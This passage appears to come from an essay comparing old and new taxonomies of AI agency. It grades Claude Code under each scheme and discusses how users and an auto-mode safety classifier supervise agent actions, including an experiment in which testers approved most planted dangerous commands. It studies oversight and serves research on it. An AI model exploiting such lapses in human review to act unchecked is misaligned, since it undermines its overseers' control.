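Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and expert systems with fixed responses fail. The three-rule vacuum cleaner also fails, because it stores nothing between percepts.

A system that passes gets a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, supported by memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent grades an ordinary robot vacuum as threshold on environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It reaches intermediate on temporal coherence, because it stores maps and a cleaning history, and on autonomy, because it works alone and returns to its charger when the battery is low. It is weakest on learning and adaptation because it doesn't improve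 with experience.

Her autonomy levels emphasise how well a system copes with errors. A trading program that stops when its data look wrong is at the threshold, and a factory controller that works out a response to an unfamiliar combination of breakdowns is advanced. If that controller needed a manager's approval for every repair, Feng and colleagues would give it a low level of autonomy, even though it could still devise the repairs just as well.

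Bent's paper covers more of the older literature than the others. She cites Shoham, Franklin and Graesser, Wooldridge and Jennings, Russell and Norvig, and Hewitt's work on actors. She credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum, though their weak and strong notions are not points on a scale.

She says her framework builds on five characteristics from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook: autonomy, perception of the environment, persistence, adaptability and the pursuit of goals. Each clearly corresponds to one of her five dimensions, with persistence matching temporal coherence. But the 1995 chapter on intelligent agents requires only that an agent perceive and act. The list of five probably comes from a later edition, which would mean she dates the idea too early.

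### Schemes from 2026

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, keep the five dimensions and collect tests and metrics for each. One metric, the Tool Dexterity Index, is an agent's total points divided by the number of opportunities. The agent gains 1 point for each optimal use of a tool, loses 1 for each misuse, and loses 0.5 each time it ignores a better tool. An agent that makes seven optimal choices, misuses one tool and twice ignores a better one scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

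They list deliberative, reactive and hybrid designs under environmental interaction, citing Wooldridge and Jennings for the division. This fits badly with the threshold Bent set a year earlier, which requires state awareness. A reactive agent, as Lassiter and Bent describe it, has no internal representation of its environment, so it would not count as an agent. Listing designs beside test scores also mixes how a system works with what it does.

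Governments have also begun to publish definitions. Singapore released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), the framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and says that agents can usually plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal set by a user. This definition lists common features without grading them.

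Raji and Bashir also say that many papers on governing agents, including those by Chan and colleagues and by Bent, rely on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy. This is only partly true of Chan and colleagues, who quote that account but use Bekey's when they separate autonomy from agency.

### The citation record

These papers cite Russell and Norvig's textbook more often than any other older work. The last column of the table below lists the main older works named in each scheme's explanation of agents, autonomy or levels. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of delegation does not appear in the table, although Chan and colleagues cite principal–agent theory, which also concerns delegated work.

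| Scheme | Dimensions or levels | Older works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Dennett; principal–agent theory; Russell and Norvig; Sutton and Barto; Bekey |
| "Levels of AGI", 2023 | Performance, generality, autonomy | Levels of automated driving |
| *The AI Agent Index*, 2025 | The same four as Chan and colleagues | Cybernetics; Franklin and Graesser; Russell and Norvig |
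| Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | One ladder, based on user input and developers' code | Russell and Norvig |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Russell and Norvig; Franklin and Graesser; Wooldridge; SAE; Vagia and colleagues' review |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Five user roles | Russell and Norvig; a definition of autonomy from robotics |
| Bent, 2025 | Environmental interaction, goals, temporal coherence, learning, autonomy | Hewitt; Shoham; Wooldridge and Jennings; Franklin and Graesser; Russell and Norvig |
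| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026 | Feng and colleagues' five roles | Sheridan and Verplank; Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens; SAE |
| Lassiter and Bent, 2026 | Bent's five dimensions, with metrics | Wooldridge and Jennings; Brooks |

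## One coding agent graded by each scheme

Grading a single system by all of these schemes shows more directly what each one measures. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a suitable example. It combines a language model, Claude, with software that runs on the user's computer or on a server. This software, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the *harness*, provides the model's tools and manages the model's input.

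### What the agent sees, stores and does

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests". Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. Its percepts are the programmer's messages, file contents, command output, and notes from the harness, such as a warning that a file has changed since Claude read it. It acts through tools that can edit files, search the web, contact outside services and run any command the programmer could run.

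During a session, the harness keeps all this text in the model's context window, which holds a limited amount. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit early instructions. A new session starts without the old conversation, but it loads the user's standing instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is smaller, of a file of notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions.

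Claude can also decide to start helper agents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each helper works in its own context window and returns a summary. When Claude starts the built-in search helper, it specifies a quick, medium or very thorough search, so it is both the user's contractor and the helper's client. A separate experimental feature, off by default, lets several sessions share a task list and message one another.

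What Claude may do without asking depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six, of which four matter here:

- In *Manual* mode, Claude can read files freely but needs approval for most edits and commands.
- In *plan* mode, it researches and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit the source code until the user approves.
- In *auto* mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones.
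- In *bypass* mode, almost everything runs without review.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 on. In any mode, the user can press Escape to stop Claude or type a correction, which Claude reads once the current tool calls finish.

### The verdicts

The table grades Claude Code in an interactive session in auto mode, with its standard tools. The verdicts come from applying each scheme's criteria to Anthropic's description of it. A question mark means someone else could reasonably apply the same criteria differently.

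| Scheme | Claude Code | Reason | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's types | Goal-based (?) | Keeps a record of the session and works towards a requested result | Simple reflex |
| Weak agency: autonomy | Yes | Runs commands without a person's approval | Yes |
| Weak agency: social ability | Yes | Briefs helper agents and questions its user | No |
| Weak agency: reactivity | Yes (?) | Responds to corrections and changed files, but only between steps | Yes |
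| Weak agency: pro-activeness | Yes (?) | Chooses steps that nobody listed, but only after a request | No (?) |
| Franklin and Graesser's definition | Agent (?) | Its edits change the test results it reads next, but it stops between requests | Agent |
| Nwana's types | Interface agent (?) | Works alone and learns through saved notes | Not an agent |
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | 7 for one command (?) | Acts, then shows the user what it did | 8 for switching the heating (?) |
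| Grades of delegation | Strong and open (?) | The user requests a result and leaves the method to the agent | Mild and closed (?) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 3 (?) | Does most of the work, but the user makes the main decisions | 1 (?) |
| Efficacy | 3 (?) | Changes real files and systems, mostly at a user's request | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | Orders and balances many subgoals | 1 |
| Generality | 3 (?) | Writes code, analyses data and drafts documents | 1 |

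The thermostat is more clearly an agent than Claude Code under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because the thermostat never stops running. Claude Code stops when it finishes a request, as a payroll program does. Claude Code probably still qualifies, because under their definition, a software agent can decide when to stop.

The thermostat and Claude Code also both score 3 on efficacy. The thermostat gets this score because it has a small effect on a physical environment. Claude Code can change digital systems directly, for example by deleting a company's database, but the efficacy matrix has no column for such changes. Its score therefore follows the grade that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

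The thermostat's autonomy score depends on how one counts its tasks. It performs "a single automated task", which is level 1, but since that is its only task, it arguably performs all its tasks without oversight, which is level 5.

All four of Claude Code's scores match those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The two could still differ in capability because the levels are broad, and on goal complexity the only higher level requires an agent to generate its own goals.

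Russell and Norvig's types are hard to apply because they depend on an agent's internal design. Anthropic's guide describes Claude breaking work into steps and adjusting them, as a goal-based agent would, but a model-based reflex agent could behave the same way. The documentation doesn't identify separate parts of the language model that store goals or predict outcomes.

Claude Code's place in Nwana's typology depends on whether saving notes counts as learning. If it doesn't, Claude Code is a collaborative agent, provided its helpers are agents too. *What is an agent?* excludes the modules of ordinary distributed programs partly because they exchange low-level messages rather than the high-level ones that agents exchange. Claude instructs its helpers in ordinary language, so the helpers meet that criterion.

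Whether Claude's case counts as strong delegation is disputable, because strong delegation requires the contractor to accept the task and commit itself to the client. Claude's reply can look like acceptance, but the documentation doesn't establish that Claude has an intention or a belief about a contract. The thermostat's case is closest to mild delegation, since its owner creates the conditions in which it will heat the room.

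### Changing one thing at a time

Three changes to the agent's setup help distinguish what each scheme grades. The first keeps the same model and tools but requires the user to approve every command. The second removes the tools, after which, according to Anthropic, Claude can only respond with text. The third keeps the tools and auto mode but lets the agent work overnight on an open-ended goal, such as making a program as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents that try to improve evaluation scores overnight and return finished changes for review in the morning.

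| Scheme | At the start | Approval for every command | No tools | Overnight, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's types | Goal-based | Same | Same (?) | Same |
| Weak agency | All four properties | Loses autonomy (?) | Keeps social ability, perhaps reactivity | Same |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Same | Not an agent (?) | Same |
| Nwana | Interface agent | Same (?) | Not an agent | Same |
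| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 (?) |
| Delegation | Strong and open | Same, with more checking | Same, but only for advice | More open, with less checking |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 | 3 (?) | 4 (?) |
| Generality | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions changes only the deployment. It lowers both the level of automation and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score, and it increases the client's checking. The agent may also no longer meet the definition of weak agency, because Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to operate without direct human intervention. Nwana requires only that an agent not need human guidance, and approving an action isn't guidance, so the agent can still count as autonomous under that definition.

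Removing the tools, which is a change to the harness, changes the most grades. Without tools, Claude can't start helpers or edit files, and presumably can't save notes. Its output then affects what it reads next only through the user's replies. It therefore fails Franklin and Graesser's definition, though someone could dispute this verdict because a chatbot's advice often affects what its user types next.

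Leaving the agent alone overnight raises its autonomy score and the level of automation, again without changing the model or its tools. Level 8 fits because the harness records every action, but people see the record only if they look. The open-ended goal of improving a number doesn't make the agent utility-based, because a utility-based agent compares expected results before it acts. This agent can pursue the goal by trying a change, measuring the program's speed afterwards, and keeping the change if the program runs faster.

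Two of the changes would have similar effects on the thermostat. If it needed its owner's approval before switching on the heating, it would drop from level 8 to level 5, even though its rule stayed the same. If someone disconnected it from the boiler, its output would no longer affect the temperature it measures, so it would fail Franklin and Graesser's definition. Leaving it alone overnight would change nothing, because people already use it that way.

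Russell and Norvig's type and the generality score stay the same under all three changes. Russell and Norvig's type still depends on both the language model and the harness, because the harness supplies the agent's memory. If the harness kept nothing from one step to the next, the same model would respond only to its latest percept, and the whole system would be a simple reflex agent. The generality score comes closest to grading the model alone.

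A user can also change just the model, by switching from Sonnet to Opus during a session. Anthropic recommends Opus for complex decisions about a program's architecture. The switch probably wouldn't change any verdict in the table, even if Opus solved problems that Sonnet couldn't, because few steps in the schemes depend on how well an agent performs.

### How closely people supervise it

A permission mode sets how much people can supervise an agent, but they may supervise it much less. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but it didn't give the number of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were harmful.

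An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
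|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers also became less careful. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. But even if real users caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss about 59% of them.

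Manual mode is nominally level 5, because nothing important runs until a person approves it. For someone who approves by habit, it works more like level 7 with a short delay. Auto mode is nominally level 7 but had the more effective check in this experiment. That check doesn't affect its level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because a machine performs it.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model that read the transcripts estimated that, on average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt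 led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

This division supports grading a typical session as open delegation. It also explains why a single level of automation describes the agent poorly, since the user may be firmly in charge of the plan while hardly looking at the commands.

Many users turn off the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, using millions of interactions across Claude Code and its public API, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according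 to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

Experienced users therefore approve less in advance but step in more often once work is under way. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gives a person time to veto an action before it starts, but none of the ten levels describes someone who watches the agent work and occasionally presses Escape to interrupt it. That kind of supervision also requires a person to be present, and the study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Its figures therefore don't cover the sessions in which people are most likely to leave the agent alone.

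## What was inherited, rediscovered, added and lost

The classical schemes gave different verdicts on the same coding agent partly because they grade different properties. Authors of current profiles have kept some of these properties, renamed others and left some out. Four tests help to sort them. A dimension is:

- *inherited* if the new scheme cites the old source and keeps its meaning;
- *rediscovered* if its meaning matches an older scheme that the new one doesn't acknowledge;
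- *new* if no classical scheme grades it;
- *lost* if classical schemes graded it and current profiles don't.

The label "rediscovered" describes only the published record, because people absorb ideas from textbooks and colleagues without remembering where they came from. Some dimensions need more than one label, since an author can cite an old source but change its meaning.

The table covers the profiles by Chan and colleagues, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by Bent, and by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*.

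| Property | Closest classical precedent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from the user | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Inherited, mostly through later scales |
| Goals and planning | Goal-based agents; ALFUS's mission complexity | Idea inherited, grading rediscovered |
| Learning and adaptability | Learning agents; Nwana's primary attributes | Inherited by Bent, missing from two profiles |
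| Environmental complexity | ALFUS's axis of the same name | Rediscovered |
| Causal impact | IBM's agency axis | Reach rediscovered, consequences for people new |
| Generality | None | New |
| Underspecified instructions | Open delegation | Rediscovered |
| Social ability | Weak agency; Nwana; IBM | Lost |
| Persistence over time | Internal state | Rediscovered, with new steps |

### Autonomy, goals and learning

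Autonomy has the clearest ancestry. Sheridan and Verplank's influence probably reached Kasirzadeh and Gabriel second-hand, through SAE's levels and a review of automation scales. Shavit and colleagues use "level 3" driving to illustrate what they call independent execution, but they cite a paper by Chan and colleagues that doesn't cite SAE. This is presumably a slip, and it shows that citations are imperfect evidence of where an idea came from.

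In these profiles, autonomy mainly means independence from the user. The other two classical meanings still appear under different names. Independence from the designer resembles Bent's learning and adaptation, and setting one's own goals is part of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level of goal complexity. Separating the three meanings is an improvement on the 1990s, when researchers used one word for all of them.

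Sheridan and Verplank also graded what the human learns after the machine has acted. Shavit and colleagues treat this as a safety practice rather than a dimension to grade. They recommend requiring approval for some actions, making the agent's activity legible to its user, and keeping the agent interruptible. This division is sensible, but it means that users of two agents with identical profiles can know very different things about what happened.

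The classical textbooks mostly distinguished agents that have goals from agents that don't. ALFUS came closer to grading the difficulty of goals, because its mission complexity included the number of subtasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider the number of steps and subgoals, but they draw on hierarchical planning research, which goes back to 1974, rather than on ALFUS.

Nwana made learning one of three primary attributes, but neither Chan and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it. Shavit and colleagues grade adaptability, meaning how well a system copes with novel or unexpected circumstances. Their example is a human customer-service representative, who can handle an unprecedented request that a rule-based system can't. Adaptability resembles the flexibility of Franklin and Graesser's "flexible" agents, which don't follow a script. It differs from learning because an agent could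 handle the request well and be no better prepared for the next one.

### Environments and their importance

ALFUS partly anticipated Shavit and colleagues' environmental complexity. Both schemes rate a system higher for succeeding in harder surroundings. Shavit and colleagues cite neither ALFUS nor any classical agent taxonomy among their 63 references, so the dimension counts as rediscovered. But ALFUS measured difficulty by factors such as rough ground, whereas Shavit and colleagues consider whether the environment spans several domains, involves several stakeholders, requires operating over long periods, or calls for several external tools.

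Causal impact also has a partial precedent. IBM graded a program's reach by the applications, services and other agents it could interact with. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add how much the environment matters to human life and well-being, which no classical agent scheme graded. On IBM's axis, a program that could change every record in a video game would have ranked close to one that could change every record in a hospital.

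They also suggest measuring impact by *empowerment*, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs. This quantifies the last clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition, that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. An agent has 1 bit of empowerment if it has two actions with reliably distinguishable results, and 10 bits if it has 1,024.

Empowerment has two problems as a measure of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it on a scale from 0 to 1, which requires choosing a maximum. If the maximum is the most that the agent's own actions permit, a thermostat that perfectly controls its two outcomes scores 1, the same as an agent with comprehensive impact. Empowerment also counts only the effects an agent can sense, so a program that sends a damaging message to a million people but never receives replies could have almost no empowerment.

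Generality is new as a graded dimension. Covrigaru and Lindsay required an autonomous system to have several top-level goals, but they cared whether it could choose among those goals, not how many kinds of task it could do. Most 1990s agents had one job, so a scale of generality would have put nearly all of them at the bottom.

### Delegation without the theory of delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone's open delegation closely matches Chan and colleagues' underspecification, since both leave the agent to work out how to achieve a result. Unlike underspecification, which describes an ability, open delegation describes a request. An agent that can plan a whole trip still receives a closed request when its user names the exact flight.

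Chan and colleagues reached the idea differently, citing principal–agent theory and a machine-learning paper on training methods that can produce many models with equally good test results but different behaviour in use. Legal scholars have also reached it independently. According to Raji and Bashir, they apply the common law of agency to AI, including its distinction between authority that a principal grants expressly and authority that others can infer from the circumstances. They also worry that the extent of an agent's discretion may be unclear, which was one of Falcone and Castelfranchi's main subjects.

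A dimension for underspecification covers only part of the older theory, which also distinguished who checks the work, whether the contractor may pass it on, and how far the contractor may depart from its instructions. But Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help leave out misunderstandings, and their analysis mainly concerns one client and one contractor. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent misunderstands and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Four parties could have reduced the risk: the model's developer by making it more reliable, the company deploying it by requiring approval, the user by withholding permission to make purchases, and the airline by insisting on a human's consent.

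The clearest loss is social ability. It was one of the four properties of weak agency, one of Nwana's primary attributes and the top of IBM's agency axis, but none of the four current profiles has a separate dimension for it. Bent counts coordination among the characters of Smallville, a simulated town of language-model agents, towards environmental interaction. In the wider literature, however, nine of the 21 papers that Raji and Bashir reviewed list coordination with other agents as an attribute of agentic AI.

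The omission matters because a profile of one agent can't describe what happens when there are many. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate the abilities and risks of whole systems. Shavit and colleagues imagine a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time and has a few staff to handle the failures. With 10,000 applications a day, the staff would normally deal with 100. If every copy of the chatbot developed the same fault on the same morning, the staff would face all 10,000, even though each copy's profile was the same as before.

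### Temporal continuity and temporal coherence

Franklin and Graesser's "temporally continuous" agents keep running, whereas Bent's *temporal coherence* depends on memory. A system can have either property without the other. A thermostat runs continuously but has no memory. A payroll program that carries forward each employee's yearly total keeps data between runs, but it stops after each one.

Raji and Bashir call temporal coherence unique and say that Bent coined it recently. They searched for literature from 2020 to 2025 and kept 21 peer-reviewed papers, so their evidence shows only that none of the 21 except Bent's listed this attribute. They also note that other authors among the 21 discuss memory under different names.

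Russell and Norvig had already used memory to separate model-based reflex agents from simple ones, as Genesereth and Nilsson had to separate hysteretic agents from tropistic ones. Bent adds grades of memory. At her lowest level, a smart-home system remembers its user's recent preferences. One level up, an assistant keeps track of its tasks across conversations. At the top, a research system recalls an approach that failed months ago and combines it with a method that has worked since. In the classical sequences, all three would count as agents with internal state.

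Pollack graded commitment to a plan in her Tileworld experiments, but none of the four profiles has a dimension for it. Temporal coherence doesn't cover it, because an agent with an excellent memory could still abandon its task at every distraction.

### Earlier scales of agency

Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong notions of agency aren't points on a spectrum, though Bent credits the pair with the first discussion of AI agenticness as a spectrum.

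Several graded schemes were also older. Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels in 1978, and Genesereth and Nilsson published their sequence of agents in 1987. These two examples could be disputed, because the first is about automation and the second is a series of designs. Covrigaru and Lindsay provide a clearer example, because in 1991 they explicitly treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Bent's own history also describes a vocabulary from 1993 in which an agent is "successful" to the extent that it accomplishes its task.

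The work of Miehling and colleagues is the most striking case of rediscovery. They grade agency by how a system chooses actions, how well it models their outcomes, and how it adapts. Their steps for choosing actions are *reactive* (using only the current observation), *stateful* (using a summary of the system's state) and *epistemic* (using flexible knowledge). These closely resemble Genesereth and Nilsson's tropistic, hysteretic and knowledge-level agents. Miehling and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's definitions of an agent, but for these steps they cite reinforcement learning, control theory and cognitive science.

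The grading of outcome models, by contrast, is new. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal knowledge. A system with *association* can detect that umbrellas and rain go together. With *intervention*, it can also predict that handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. With *counterfactuals*, it can work out whether someone who got wet would have stayed dry with an umbrella.

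| System | Choosing actions | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Uses context |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Uses context |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Updates its parameters |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflects on its methods |

Although this is a profile, its five examples form a ladder, since each system scores at least as high as the one listed before it in every column and higher in at least one. A robotic gripper therefore ranks above a language model, which makes sense only if generality doesn't count. The language model's grade is also disputable for today's agents. Claude Code, for example, can edit a program, run it and see what changed, so it can at least learn the effects of its actions by experiment.

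### Is "agentic AI" a new name for an old idea?

Botti, who works on multi-agent systems, makes the most direct case that the wheel already exists. His argument has six steps:

1. By the 1990s, researchers had defined an intelligent agent as autonomous, reactive, pro-active and social, and were studying groups of agents as multi-agent systems.
2. Companies now use "agentic AI" for systems that pursue a high-level goal with little supervision, divide it into subtasks and often coordinate several components.
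3. Each of these abilities has a classical counterpart. Choosing a tool is a way of choosing an action, and a planner that hands subtasks to other programs is a familiar way to organise a multi-agent system.
4. A language model is one technique for choosing actions. The concept of an agent neither requires it nor rules it out.
5. "Agentic AI" is therefore a new name for intelligent agents, and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems.
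6. New names lead newcomers to overlook decades of research, so they are likely to repeat old mistakes.

The first four steps are largely right, but Botti's history is not careful enough for his argument. He attributes the definition based on "flexible" autonomous action to Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995, but it comes from their 1998 paper with Sycara. He then uses a thermostat as an example of an agent, which that paper rejects because a thermostat isn't flexible.

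In one of Botti's main examples, IBM describes an agentic home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti replies that this is simply a multi-agent system, but under the 1998 definition it is one only if the thermostat's program is flexible enough to be an agent. Otherwise, it is a single program controlling several devices.

The fifth step follows if the question is what *kind* of system these are, but the old vocabulary may still be insufficient, because two systems can share all four properties and differ enormously in degree. Botti accepts something close to this. He contrasts a traditional BDI agent, which knows only a fixed library of plans, with a language model that can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps, and he calls the difference a leap in capability.

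Botti's sixth step is a prediction, and his best argument for it is about communication. Language-model agents usually instruct one another in improvised natural language. If one scheduling agent writes "Tuesday at three", another may not know whether this is a proposal, a question or a confirmation. Agent researchers of the 1990s designed languages such as KQML, in which the sender labels each message with what it is doing, such as asking or informing. They used separate languages to express a message's content and to define its terms. They also developed auctions, negotiation methods and reputation measures for deciding which agent does what. Botti suggests that a virtual sales team, with one agent finding customers, another writing emails and a third scheduling calls, would do better with such methods than by trial and error.

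That suggestion is plausible but needs testing. The older languages were designed for programs that couldn't understand ordinary sentences, so language models may need less structure. They may still need some when a mistake would be expensive, for example if one agent treats another's question as permission to pay.

A different reply to Botti is that current profiles serve a purpose most agent taxonomies of the 1990s didn't have. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from programs, and Nwana wanted to organise a survey. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match safeguards to systems, and they give a reason for each dimension. Autonomy indicates how much oversight an agent needs, and efficacy indicates how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how people can check the agent's work. They can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but they have no test that simple for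 a long plan that balances conflicting aims. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

Raji and Bashir give a similar reason for considering memory. An agent that stores personal data for later use may conflict with privacy laws that limit how long organisations keep data and what they use it for. *The AI Agent Index* uses graded characteristics differently, to describe agentic systems alongside what their developers disclose about safety. Only 19.4% of the systems came with a formal safety policy, and developers reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

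This reply is convincing on generality and on the consequences of an agent's actions, but weaker on autonomy, because Sheridan and his colleagues were already grading the division of work to help people control machines safely. A regulator interested in oversight could learn as much from that research as from the agent taxonomies that Botti defends.

### Old faults in new profiles

Nwana admitted that his single list collapsed a multi-dimensional space. Current authors keep several dimensions, but some still mix different things. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's abilities, yet they count generality twice. They give a system credit for goal complexity if it can answer questions about both programming and law, and for environmental complexity if it can play any board game, not just chess. A narrow system that manages one very difficult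 environment, such as a power grid, could lose points on both dimensions for lacking breadth.

Dimensions can also overlap because one change affects several of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and Bent acknowledges that learning depends heavily on temporal coherence. This overlap is harmless if readers consider each dimension separately, but adding the scores counts a single improvement twice.

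Unequal steps between levels also remain a problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to give their levels of goal complexity a mathematical basis by matching them to classes of computational problem. They associate level 1 with P, the problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and both levels 3 and 4 with NP, the problems whose solutions it can check reasonably quickly. But every problem in P is also in NP, so membership in NP doesn't distinguish level 3 from level 1 or level 4. They put AlphaGo at level 2, although Go, when generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

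They also propose measuring a goal by the length of its shortest description, but this doesn't measure how hard the goal is to achieve. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet winning is extremely hard. Printing a particular list of a million random digits has a very long description, but any computer that has the list can do it.

Few current authors add their scores into one total, so most avoid choosing the weights that would affect it. Readers can still compare systems by a single quantity, however, if the scores are drawn as a shape. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-sided shape with one corner on each axis. The Waymo car's four scores add up to 14 and AlphaGo's to 7, a ratio of two to one. The area of each shape is half the product of its two diagonals, which is 24 for the car and either 5 or 6 for AlphaGo, depending on the order of the axes. A reader who compares the areas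 by eye will therefore see a ratio of at least four to one.
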